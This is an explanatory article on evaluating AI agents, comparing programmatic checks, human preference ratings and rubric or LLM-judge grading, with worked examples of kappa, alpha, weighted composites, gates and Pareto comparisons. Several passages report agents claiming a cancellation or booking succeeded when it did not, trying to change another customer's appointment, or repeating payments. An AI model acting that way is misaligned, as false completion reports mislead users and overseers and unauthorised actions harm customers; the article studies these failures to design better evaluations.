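# Combining objective metrics, human preference and rubric grading in the evaluation of AI agents

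## The three kinds of measure and what each one misses

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a loop in which the system observes its surroundings, plans, calls a tool, checks the result, updates its memory and repeats. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question about refunds with text, an agent handling a refund request may look up an account, move money and write to a company's records, so its builders and buyers need to know whether it did those things properly.

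There are three common ways to measure how well an agent did its work. Software can inspect what the agent did and record how long it took and what it cost. People can say which of two results they prefer, or how satisfied they were with one. A grader, either a person or another language model, can score the work against written criteria. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluations of agents typically combine code, model graders and human graders. Combining them is useful because each kind of measure misses failures that another easily detects.

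### What the agent reports and what it leaves behind

Suppose a customer writes to a video-streaming company's support agent to cancel her subscription. Company rules require the agent to verify her identity, end the service on the last day she has paid for, offer a discount at most once, and send a confirmation. The agent has a tool for each task.

The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with every message, tool call and result in order. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards, such as whether the subscription record reads "cancelled". The agent's closing message, "I have cancelled your subscription", is part of the trajectory, and what it claims about the outcome can be false. Anthropic makes the same distinction with the example of a flight-booking agent, whose statement that it has booked a flight doesn't count as success unless the reservation exists in the database.

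Agents fairly often give a reply that passes grading but fail another check on the same task. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) ran sixteen systems through 555 simulated business tasks, each with a simulated customer. On 402 of those tasks, a language model graded the agent's replies, while code checked the tool calls and, for some tasks, the final records. In 650 of the resulting 6,432 runs, about one in ten, the reply passed but another check failed. In 508 of the 650, the agent had skipped a required operation or performed it too few times. Not all 650 runs necessarily involved a false claim, since a required operation can be a lookup or a log entry, and only 44 failed a check on the expected final state, though most of the tasks had no such check.

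The outcome can also look better than the trajectory. In one task, a user asks to move an appointment that belongs to another customer. Thirteen of the sixteen systems tried to release it. The simulated company's software blocked all nineteen attempts, so the appointment didn't change and a check of the final records alone would have found nothing wrong. Twelve of those thirteen runs also passed the check on the reply.

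Evaluators disagree about how much of the path to grade. Banerjee and colleagues fail a run that omits a required call or makes calls in the wrong order. Anthropic warns that such tests are brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes the designers did not foresee, and advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. A workable rule is to grade a step only if someone has a stake in the step itself. The streaming company cares that the agent verifies identity before it touches the account, but has no reason to care which help page the agent reads first.

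### Programmatic checks, latency and cost

For the cancellation, a programmatic check is a few lines of code that run after the agent finishes. The code queries the database for the subscription's status and end date, confirms that no other customer's record changed, and checks the trajectory to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity before cancelling. Nobody uses judgement during grading, and the same records always give the same verdict.

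Latency and cost come from the same logs. Latency is the elapsed time, either for each response or for the whole task, and cost is usually the price of the text that the model reads and writes. Banerjee and colleagues report both separately from the success rate, which matters because systems with similar success rates can differ widely in cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 83.6% of the tasks for $16.12, while Claude Opus 5 passed 82.7% for $191. Speed alone is a poor guide to success, since the system with the lowest average model latency, 5.86 seconds, also tied for the lowest success rate.

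Code misses any problem that nobody thought to write a check for. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of ride-booking agents, includes a run in which the user twice told the agent to "handle it" and the agent asked for the same address three more times. A metric that measures only success gives that run the same score as a smooth one. Similarly, our streaming customer could have to confirm her email address four times before the agent cancels. The database check would still pass, but the company could see from a satisfaction score of two out of five that something had gone wrong. A program can count excess turns, as *RideWay* does, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

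Checks can also fail good work. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, though Anthropic judged its solution better for the user than the expected one. Checks can also pass bad work. Banerjee and colleagues gave sixteen runs to an auditor who did not know the code's verdicts. The auditor agreed with fourteen of the verdicts and rejected two runs that the code had passed. One of those two ended with three recorded payments of $55, the last made after the customer had asked only for a receipt. The researchers picked the sixteen runs to probe weak spots, so two in sixteen is not an estimate of how often this happens.

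### Preference ratings

A preference rating is a person's choice between two results, or a satisfaction score for one. The company might show reviewers two cancellation chats and ask which was better, or ask the customer to rate the chat out of five when it closes. Preference ratings are useful because nobody has to list in advance what makes a chat good. The ratings reflect tone, effort and clarity, as well as qualities the company had never considered.

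Human preference ratings also miss whatever the rater cannot see. Suppose one agent writes, "All done! You won't be charged again, and we'd love to have you back," without having called the cancellation tool. Another writes, "Cancelled, effective 31 May," after actually cancelling the subscription. A reviewer who sees only the two chats may well prefer the first, but a one-line database query would show that only the second agent did the task. The first agent's customer would find out only when next month's charge arrived, long after she had given it five stars.

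*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that crowd comparisons of rival outputs can favour long or assertive answers over accurate ones, and that raters often award "helpfulness" scores without verifying that the task was complete. Human ratings are still the best available evidence of what people like, but they are a poor way to check the contents of a database.

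### Rubric scores

A rubric is a list of written criteria, often with weights. For the cancellation, it might require the agent to state the date service ends, explain any remaining charge, acknowledge the customer's reason for leaving, and avoid pressing the discount on her. The grader marks each item, so the company can see the reasons for the score, which a bare preference does not provide. A language model used as the grader is usually called an LLM judge.

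A rubric can miss errors that its criteria don't cover or that don't appear in the evidence the grader sees. One run in *CRM-Agent-Bench* shows both problems. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, took a customer's $15.50 payment, awarded the 155 loyalty points it earned and reported that number correctly. When the customer pressed for details that the tools had not returned, the agent wrongly said that it had made up its earlier result, and later ran the entire checkout again. The LLM judge passed the reply because it met the criterion of reporting 155 points, but the programmatic check on the final state failed the run because the loyalty balance was 310.

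That judge was given only the user's instruction and the visible replies. A judge with the whole trajectory might have noticed the second payment, but it might also have given weight to a fluent explanation of it. This is why Banerjee and colleagues withhold the tool calls from the judge and check them with code.

### Objective, subjective and intersubjective

These measures differ in the kind of judgement behind them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* describes two people outside, one of whom finds the weather chilly and the other pleasant. Their judgements are subjective and vary with the person, while a thermometer reads 20°C for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives a similar example of a room whose temperature is independent of how hot or cold it feels to different people.

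Whether the subscription record reads "cancelled" is objective in this sense. Whether the company should end service immediately or at the end of the month is a separate question, which someone had to decide before anyone could write the check. The customer's enjoyment of the exchange is subjective, and she is the authority on it. No instrument can measure whether the agent was pushy about the discount, but that judgment is more than one person's feeling. Support managers can give reasons for their views and change each other's minds, and a manager who calls a single polite offer pushy is applying a different standard from others in the field.

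A judgement of this sort is intersubjective, meaning that no instrument can settle it and its credibility depends on how far competent raters agree. Philosophers use the word more broadly for any agreement between observers, including agreement on a thermometer reading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that such agreement does not prove objective truth, because another observer might still disagree.

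A rubric can replace a private opinion, such as "I found it pushy", with a standard that raters share, such as "The agent offers a discount no more than once". Even code could apply that standard, but it no longer measures pushiness, because a single offer can be obnoxious. The criterion "the offer is not pushy" keeps the original question but leaves each rater to apply their own threshold. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports the same problem with a criterion that pictures of a Kerala sari "must not contain heavy embellishment". The criterion specified what to judge but didn't define "heavy", so annotators had to decide for themselves, and their agreement was 0.58.

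Better wording can fix only some of this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health, and their disagreements followed their clinical frameworks, which differed on what an AI system should do in such a conversation. They disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. Anthropic advises that a good task is one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. That is sound advice for a test suite that engineers run every night, but in mental health it would exclude the cases that people most need to examine.

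### Putting a number on agreement

A judgement that relies on agreement between raters requires a measure of that agreement. The obvious statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. However, raters can often agree by chance, particularly when one verdict is much more common than the other.

Suppose two support managers each read the same 100 cancellation runs and decide whether the agent handled the discount acceptably.

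| | Manager B: pass | Manager B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager A: pass** | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| **Manager A: fail** | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 88 passes and 2 failures, so percent agreement is 90%. Cohen's kappa asks how far this exceeds the agreement to expect if each manager had handed out the same number of passes and failures at random:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

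Pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both managers would pass a run with probability 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649 and both would fail it with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, so Pₑ is 0.8698. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) = 0.0302 / 0.1302, or about 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Kappa is low because the managers rarely agreed on failures. Of the 12 runs that at least one manager failed, both failed only 2. Their 90% agreement comes almost entirely from runs that both passed. If the verdicts had split evenly, with 45 joint passes, 45 joint failures and the same 10 disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

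The same thing happens in real evaluations. Banerjee and colleagues had pairs of people rate 108 agent replies. The pairs agreed on the overall verdict 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. They agreed on whether a reply contained an uncorrected contradiction 87.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.40 because nearly every answer was "no". *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found agreement above 90% but kappa below 0.25 between LLM judges on whether research plans were free of ethical problems, because nearly all the plans were. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their bounds, one LLM judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for one type of violation and −0.01 for another that hardly ever occurred.

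Not every gap between raw agreement and kappa has this cause. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges and found that "85% agreement" with people on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Ties, which their agreement figure leaves out, are a more likely explanation than the one they give, which is that the set's labels are balanced. Balance lowers chance agreement, and with two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

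Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were pooled and paired at random. The managers' pool holds 186 passes and 14 failures, so a random pair differs 13.1% of the time and alpha is 1 − 0.100 / 0.131, or 0.24. For two raters and a yes-or-no question, then, alpha is close to kappa. But alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a five-point scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. By a common convention, values above 0.80 are strong and those from 0.67 to 0.80 are acceptable. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) applies this convention to ratings of emergency braking. Like kappa, alpha falls when one verdict is rare.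 In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters who agreed 95.57% of the time on one behaviour had an alpha of 0.101.

Some researchers respond by changing the statistic. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) drops kappa for its lopsided validation sets and reports raw agreement with two coefficients that rare verdicts affect less, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. On the managers' table these are 0.80 and 0.89. The same 100 verdicts therefore yield 0.23 with kappa and 0.89 with AC1, and the higher figure does not resolve the managers' disagreement over ten failures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha, which is safer. Printing the four counts is safer still, because readers can calculate the other statistics from them.

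Collecting more failures also helps. Banerjee and colleagues deliberately included many in their sample, and the LLM judge had failed 51 of the 108 replies. This gave the raters something to disagree about, but it also means that the resulting percentages describe the sample and not the agents' ordinary work.

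## Rules for turning several measures into one verdict

Suppose the streaming company has tested two support agents on success rate, average time per task and rubric score. If one agent is better on all three, the choice is easy. Often neither is, and the company needs a rule for trading one measure against another.

Rules for combining measures can produce a verdict on a single run or on the agent as a whole. For a single run, such as one cancellation request, Anthropic lists three options: require the graders' combined score to reach a threshold, require every grader to pass, or mix the two. A verdict on the whole agent covers hundreds of runs and usually takes speed and price into account. In Anthropic's example of a refund agent, graders check the ticket, the tool calls, the quality of the replies and the number of turns, while the evaluation only tracks latency.

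### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The weights usually add up to 1, and the ratio between two weights determines how much of one measure makes up for a loss in the other. If success has a weight of 0.5 and speed has 0.25, one extra point of success makes up for two lost points of speed, whether the agent is already excellent or barely works.

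Measures in seconds, dollars and percentages have to be put on a common scale before they can be combined, and the choice of scale matters as much as the weights. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) combines cost, latency, efficacy, assurance (safety and compliance with policy) and reliability, each with a default weight of 0.2. It uses min–max scaling for cost and latency, which gives the best agent in the batch the top mark and the worst agent zero. A common alternative is the Z-score, the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below the average. With either method, an agent's score depends on which other agents were tested.

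A weighted sum can also hide a serious failure. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores ten aspects of an agent's work out of 100 and gives security a weight of 0.08. An agent with zero for security and full marks for everything else would get 92. To prevent this, *AgentAudit* caps the total at 30 whenever security, execution integrity (whether the agent kept to the expected path) or faithfulness to tool outputs scores 29.9 or less.

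The cap solves one problem but creates another, because the total jumps at the threshold. If that agent's security score were 30, its total would be 94.4, but at 29.9 its total would be 30. The choice of triggers is also odd. A low score on execution integrity can trigger the cap, even though that measure has the lowest of the ten weights, 0.06. Nag and colleagues gave it that weight because they regard drift from the expected path as a sign of quality rather than an outright error.

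### Gates, caps and all-must-pass rules

A gate is a check that a run must pass before any other score counts. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use gates, caps and a weighted sum together to grade coding agents on changes to unfamiliar software. Each task has a list of criteria, most of them automated tests, with scores cᵢ between 0 and 1 and weights wᵢ that add up to 1. The score for a run is:

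- 0, if any gate fails;
- the smaller of Σwᵢcᵢ and a cap, if the gates pass but a "blocker" fails;
- Σwᵢcᵢ otherwise.

A typical gate requires that the agent left the project's own tests unchanged. A blocker is a criterion that the task's author considers essential, and failing one caps the run's score, for example at 0.60. A run that earns 0.85 on the weighted criteria but fails a blocker would then get 0.60, while one that earns 0.50 would stay at 0.50, because the cap only lowers scores above it.

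The reason for this design is that a maintainer, the person who decides whether a change goes into the software, would refuse some changes however good the rest of the work was. Making everything pass or fail, though, would put the four weakest of the seven models almost level. Vrdoljak and colleagues point out that these models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 40.0%, well ahead of the other three, which score between 32% and 34%.

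Some evaluators require an agent to pass every check. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a common format for testing agents in which a scenario fails if any declared check fails, whether the check concerns the answer, the tool calls or the supporting evidence. This catches an agent that reaches the right answer by a forbidden route, but each added check makes the scenario harder to pass. An agent that passes each of five independent checks 95% of the time will pass all five on only 77% of its runs. Wattamwar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence yet that their protocol finds more defects than checking outcomes alone.

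Latency can also work as a gate. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of a countdown link that disappears before the agent clicks it. The slow agent has failed the task, so it makes no sense to score it as a success with a small deduction for speed. The paper recommends plotting the success rate against the deadline so that readers can apply their own time limits.

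### PARADISE: learning the weights from satisfaction

All of these rules require someone to choose the weights or the gates. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed getting the weights from users instead. It dealt with spoken dialogue agents, such as systems that people talk to when looking up a train. Evaluators would measure task success and the dialogue's efficiency and quality, ask users how satisfied they were, and use regression to find how much each measure contributes to satisfaction.

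Their example compares two ways of confirming what a caller has said. Agent A asks a direct yes-or-no question, such as whether the caller wants to go from Trento to Milan. Agent B includes its understanding in the next question and relies on the caller to object if it is wrong. In the sample dialogues, both agents find the same evening train from Turin to Milan, but Agent A takes 23 utterances and Agent B takes 10. An earlier study had found that A was more successful but its dialogues were about twice as long. That study had no way to determine whether success or dialogue length mattered more.

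**Task success.** Walker and colleagues describe each task as a list of facts that the agent and the caller must exchange: departure city, arrival city, morning or evening, and departure time. They compare the facts exchanged in each dialogue with a key of correct values and measure the agreement with kappa, treating the dialogue and the key as the two raters.

In 100 invented dialogues with each agent, the share of facts that match the key is 0.795 for Agent A and 0.59 for Agent B. The share expected by chance is 0.079 for both, so kappa is 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B.

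Correcting for chance is meant to make easy and hard tasks comparable, because an agent is more likely to understand a caller by luck when the caller chooses between two options than among fourteen. But the corrected score, kappa, depends on how the evaluator counts the options. Walker and colleagues note that pooling cities and times into one table lowers chance agreement and inflates kappa. For Agent A's departure cities alone, chance agreement is 0.265 and kappa is 0.70.

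A cost is anything a designer wants to reduce, such as elapsed time, the number of utterances or the number of repairs. A repair is an utterance that corrects a misunderstanding. An utterance that serves two purposes counts as half an utterance toward each. In the only repair in Agent B's sample dialogue, the caller corrects the departure city and also asks for an evening train, so it counts as half a repair.

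**The performance function.** Success and costs go into one formula:

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

The normalization function N turns each measure into a Z-score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In one example, dialogues average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, so a dialogue of 23 utterances scores −0.83. Once every measure is on this scale, the size of its weight shows how much it matters.

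**Finding the weights.** To find α and the wᵢ, Walker and colleagues run a multiple linear regression with user satisfaction as the quantity to predict. The illustration uses a smaller set of invented data, with eight users for each agent and satisfaction ratings from 1 to 6. In a first regression, only kappa and repairs are significant predictors. The number of utterances drops out, partly because it is nearly redundant: its correlation with repairs is 0.91. A second regression without it gives:

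Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

These two measures account for 92% of the variance in satisfaction, which is high but unsurprising in data made up for the purpose. Agent A still succeeds more often among the sixteen users, but loses overall:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Mean repairs | 27 | 10.1 |
| Contribution of success | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Contribution of repairs | −0.54 | +0.54 |
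| **Performance** | **−0.44** | **+0.44** |
| Mean satisfaction | 2 | 3.5 |

Agent A leads in success by about half a standard deviation, but its excess of repairs is about 1.4 standard deviations, and repairs have nearly twice the weight of success. A would come out ahead only if success had nearly three times the weight of repairs. The evaluator must also show that the difference between the agents is not due to chance. A t-test on the difference of 0.88 gives only p < 0.07, which Walker and colleagues call a trend. They expect that a larger group of users would probably settle the question.

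### What the fitted formula takes for granted

The formula is additive, so each extra repair lowers performance by the same amount whether or not the task succeeded, and each gain in success raises it by the same amount however tedious the conversation was. Walker and colleagues assume this because success and costs appear to be independent in the decision-theoretic sense, meaning that how much a person cares about one does not depend on the level of the other. They add that real satisfaction data might show otherwise, in which case an evaluator could transform the data, rework the model or add interaction terms, which let the effect of repairs depend on whether the task succeeded.

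The fitted formula can score a quick failure above a slow success. If the agent got nearly everything wrong (kappa of 0.19) and the caller never noticed, so that there were no repairs, the formula would give the dialogue 0.54. It gives only 0.20 to a dialogue in which one of the invented users got every fact right after 20 repairs and rated the experience 3 out of 6. Travellers seem unlikely to prefer the quick failure. The sixteen dialogues can't show whether they would, because all six that failed had at least 18 repairs, so the formula's score for a quick failure is an extrapolation.

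Satisfaction also has to be a good measure of performance. A customer who believes a false "All done!" may give five stars, and a regression fitted to those ratings will undervalue success. Walker and colleagues point out a different limitation. Their measure of success treats all correct answers alike, so an agent that offers a slow local train gets the same credit as one that finds the express.

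Once the weights are known, an evaluator can predict satisfaction without surveying anyone, which is much of the method's appeal. But Walker and colleagues warn against assuming that a fitted function will apply to other agents or tasks, and recommend repeating the estimation over many of them to see which factors generalise. For example, a traveller on a station platform may mind repairs more than someone planning a holiday. Later researchers fitted the model to real users.

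*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to newer measures. It has a language model write candidate criteria for a task, adds existing metrics from a collection of 48, converts all the scores to Z-scores and fits weights to human feedback. It needs fewer than 100 pieces of feedback, so there may be as many measures as ratings. Many of the measures also overlap, as utterances and repairs did in PARADISE. Ordinary regression handles these conditions badly, so *AutoMetrics* uses partial least squares, which looks for the weighted combination that varies most closely with the human ratings. It then keeps the measures with the largest weights and fits again.

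They then compare the resulting scores with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, tau was 0.38 for product descriptions, 0.37 for travel plans and 0.15 for code edits. These results beat the alternatives they tried but leave much of human judgement unexplained. The choice of judge also matters. With the older GPT-4o-mini, tau for travel plans was −0.03. Learned weights are better grounded than guessed ones, but an evaluator still has to check how well they predict human ratings.

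### KnowU-Bench: a different blend for each task

One set of weights for every task is a crude tool when some tasks are mostly about facts and others mostly about taste. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, test agents that operate a mobile phone for a particular user, and vary the weights by task. In one task, a student who is short of money tells the agent to ask his mother for some. Code can check that the message went to the right person. Whether it sounds like him, with slang and emoji, is a matter for an LLM judge with a rubric. The score for task i is:

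Sᵢ = λᵢ·S_rule + (1 − λᵢ)·S_llm

S_rule is the result of the programmatic checks, S_llm is the judge's score, and λᵢ is a number from 0 to 1. It is 1 for tasks that code can settle entirely and 0 for tasks that only a judge can assess. For personalised tasks, Chen and colleagues base it on the share of requirements that depend on the user's preferences, so that the judge counts for more as that share grows. (They describe λ itself as proportional to the share, but λ multiplies the programmatic score, so it is 1 − λ that has to grow.)

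Suppose two of a task's five requirements depend on preferences. The judge then gets a weight of 0.4 and the checks get 0.6. An agent that passes the checks and gets 0.5 from the judge scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

This is a sensible way to set a weight, and it is easier to defend than a single weight for the whole benchmark. However, it counts all requirements equally, even though sending the money request to the wrong person is surely worse than leaving out the emoji.

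Chen and colleagues also compared the scores with four experts' ratings of 26 trajectories. The blended scores were closer to the experts' average than scores from the rules alone. This supports including a judge but not any particular value of λ, since they report no results for other values. The expert ratings could have been used to fit the weights by regression, as in PARADISE, although 26 trajectories would not determine the weights very precisely.

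The choice of λ hardly affects the success rate, one of the benchmark's headline figures, because a task counts as a success only if its score is above 0.99. With λ at 0.6, an agent that passes every check still needs more than 0.975 from the judge. The success rate therefore works almost like an all-must-pass rule, and the blend mainly affects the average score. The success rate and the average score can rank agents differently. On the hard personalised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview more often got most of the way and had an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.57 for Seed 2.0 Pro, but Seed succeeded on 27.9% of the tasks and Gemini on 20.9%.

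### Weights that nobody has checked

PARADISE fits its weights to users' ratings, and KnowU-Bench at least compares its blended scores with experts' scores. Many composites do neither. Nag and colleagues say that AgentAudit's weights "remain to be calibrated empirically". *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), which rates language models for financial work on seven dimensions, describes its default weights as informed by practitioners but not derived from data.

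A framework that sets no overall weights can still contain unchecked weights within its individual metrics. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) proposes eleven metrics, from goal completion to business value per dollar. It prescribes no weights for combining them and leaves an overall index to future work, but several of the metrics are themselves composites. The output quality score is 40% correctness, 30% completeness, 20% relevance and 10% presentation, and the autonomy measure counts a long task twice as heavily as a short one. No evidence from outside the framework supports these weights, and the paper's data could not have tested them, because all 3,000 task results, including the human ratings, were simulated.

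One of these weights, the number of tokens that each tool call counts as, can greatly change an agent's efficiency score. The framework calculates this score by adding the tokens (the units of text that a model generates) that an agent uses to the token equivalent of its tool calls. A worked example in the main text counts each call as 100 tokens, so an agent that uses 2,000 tokens and 20 calls to complete ten tasks scores 400 per task. The appendix counts each call as 1,000 tokens, which would raise the same agent's score to 2,200. The choice of conversion could therefore determine whether an agent that makes many tool calls but writes little appears efficient.

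Mehta compared the five-part composite with ratings from fifteen people who lead AI deployments at companies. Its correlation with their ratings of how ready agents were for use was 0.83, against 0.41 for efficacy alone. The ratings were opinions, and nobody tracked the agents in production, so Mehta goes too far in describing this as predicting success in production. Still, most composites have less outside support than this. The experts also valued reliability most, which is a reason to question the equal weights.

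An easier test is to change the weights and see whether the ranking changes. *DSAEval* (2026) grades data science agents on their reasoning, code and results. Its rankings stayed very stable under other weights, and the top model changed only when code counted for everything. If the same agents lead on every measure, almost any weights will put them on top. *CM-LRS* defends the equal weights in its headline results similarly, arguing that the gap between the leading models and its open-weights baseline is too wide for any plausible weights to reverse. But the buyers who most need a composite score are usually choosing between close rivals with different strengths, whose ranking depends on the weights.

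An evaluator without satisfaction data can get better weights by asking experts to compare the dimensions two at a time. Seven dimensions require 21 comparisons per expert, and *CM-LRS* recommends checking the answers for consistency. Some evaluators instead use principal component analysis, which finds the combination of measures along which the agents differ most. This needs no experts, but *CM-LRS* notes that it captures variance rather than importance. If every agent tested is equally secure, security gets almost no weight, even if the buyer cares about it a lot.

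### Reporting the measures separately

An evaluator can also keep the measures separate and check which agents dominate others. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The agents that no other agent dominates make up the Pareto frontier. Choosing one agent on the frontier over another means accepting a worse result on some measure. Nobody has a reason to choose an agent off the frontier unless it has an advantage that the evaluator didn't measure.

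Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, report results this way for agents that operate a desktop computer. On OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, these were some of the strongest results:

| Agent and reasoning effort | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 87.6% | 86 s |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 90.8% | 90 s |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 91.6% | 127 s |

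On score and time, none of the three dominates another. Including price changes the comparison, because Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matches the top score in almost the same time for $0.11 a task instead of $0.71. Aggarwal and colleagues found that no model family was best on performance, speed and cost together. Some agents were clearly off the frontier. Kimi K3, for example, matched the score of GPT-6 Astra at high effort but took 4.4 times as long.

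*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that combining score and cost into one ratio, such as points per dollar, can favour a cheap agent that isn't accurate enough to use. On OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort costs about one cent a task and earns several times more points per dollar than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its score of 61.8% is too low for a company that needs nine in ten tasks done properly. The paper recommends plotting the frontier first, then applying the limits of the job, such as a minimum pass rate or a maximum cost or latency per task.

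*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends reporting total cost divided by the number of verified successes. This measure is better because failed attempts raise the cost per success. But it counts only the cost of running the agent and checking its work. It leaves out the costs that a failure causes later, such as a disputed charge and an angry phone call after a failed cancellation.

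Pareto comparisons usually ignore noise. Over five repeats, GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% with a spread of 1.8 points, so the 0.8-point gap between it and the extra-high setting may be luck. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) labels the Pareto-optimal agents on each benchmark but uses each agent's best run, which favors agents whose results vary a lot. Adding measures also makes it harder for one agent to dominate another, until nearly every agent is on the frontier and the comparison can rule out very few.

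People also get the definition of Pareto optimality wrong. Mehta labels ReAct-GPT-o3 Pareto-optimal, although Domain-Tuned, another agent in the same table, beats it on every column. Mehta also calls Reflexion dominated because a rival comes close to its accuracy at a quarter of the price, but Reflexion has the highest accuracy of all the agents, so none of them dominates it. Reflexion may well be poor value, but deciding that requires a judgement about what 2.2 points of accuracy are worth, which Pareto comparison is meant to avoid.

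### Two agents, several winners

Suppose the streaming company tests a fast agent and a careful agent on cancellations:

| | Fast agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84% | 96% |
| Average time per task | 30 s | 60 s |
| Rubric score for the replies | 86 | 80 |

The fast agent is quicker and writes more pleasant replies, and the careful agent more often does the job. Here is what happens under each rule:

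| Rule | Fast agent | Careful agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, min–max scaling for time | 90.0 | 58.7 | Fast |
| Weights learned from satisfaction | 4.10 stars | 3.92 stars | Fast |
| Success as a gate, then the rubric score | 72.2 | 76.8 | Careful |
| Blend with λ = 0.75 | 84.5 | 92.0 | Careful |
| Blend with λ = 0.2 | 85.6 | 83.2 | Fast |
| Pareto comparison | ahead on time and rubric | ahead on success | Neither |

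**Equal weights.** With only two agents, min–max scaling gives the fast agent 100 for time and the careful agent 0. The 30-second difference between them therefore counts for as much as the difference between an agent that always succeeds and one that never does, which nobody at the company believes is right. Adding a third agent that takes 13 minutes, even one nobody would buy, widens the range of times and raises the careful agent's time score from 0 to 96. The careful agent's total becomes 90.7 and it overtakes the fast agent, although neither agent has changed.

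**Learned weights.** Suppose a regression on customers' ratings gave this formula: stars = 1 + 2 × success rate + 0.02 × rubric score − 0.01 × seconds. The careful agent gains 0.24 stars for its higher success rate but loses 0.30 for the extra half minute and 0.12 for its lower rubric score. By using this formula, the company would accept the trade-offs implied by its customers' ratings, even though some of those customers hadn't yet found out that their cancellation had failed.

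Under the **gate** rule, each run gets its rubric score if the cancellation went through and zero if it didn't. If successful and failed runs have the same average rubric score, the fast agent gets 0.84 × 86 = 72.2. Speed doesn't affect the score.

Under the blend, the careful agent wins whenever λ is above one third. A high λ suits a plain cancellation, where most requirements can be checked against records, while a low λ might suit a conversation with a customer who is unsure about leaving, where most requirements concern tone. The company could reasonably use different agents for the two. In either case, a failed cancellation still gets marks for its wording, which it would not under the gate.

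In a Pareto comparison, neither agent dominates the other, so the company needs its own criterion to choose between them. It must choose the careful agent if it requires at least 90% success, or the fast one if it requires an average time under 45 seconds.

For ordinary cancellations, the gate seems closest to what the company and its customers want. The fast agent saves each customer half a minute and is a little nicer to talk to, but it leaves 160 of every 1,000 customers who ask to cancel still subscribed, compared with 40 for the careful agent.

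## User studies of success, speed and satisfaction

The formula that predicted star ratings for the streaming company was made up. To fit a real one, researchers have people work with an agent, record what happens, and compare the records with what they say afterwards. In studies going back to the 1990s, such formulas account for roughly half of the variation in satisfaction within one experiment, and often much less when the system or the users change.

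### Train times by telephone

TOOT was a spoken dialogue agent that looked up train times for callers. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Pan, 1999) reported a test of TOOT with 20 technical summer employees at AT&T, all new to such systems. Each carried out four tasks, such as finding the train from Baltimore to Chicago that left closest to 8 a.m. on a Saturday. Half could say "change strategy" at any point to make TOOT ask narrower questions or repeat back what it had heard, while the other half had to keep its initial settings.

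After each of the 80 calls, the caller wrote down the train's departure and travel times, which showed whether the task had succeeded, and answered eight questions about the system. Each answer scored from 1 to 5, so satisfaction could range from 8 to 40. Callers who could change the strategy succeeded in 80% of their calls and had an average satisfaction of 31.6. The others succeeded in 55% and averaged 26.7.

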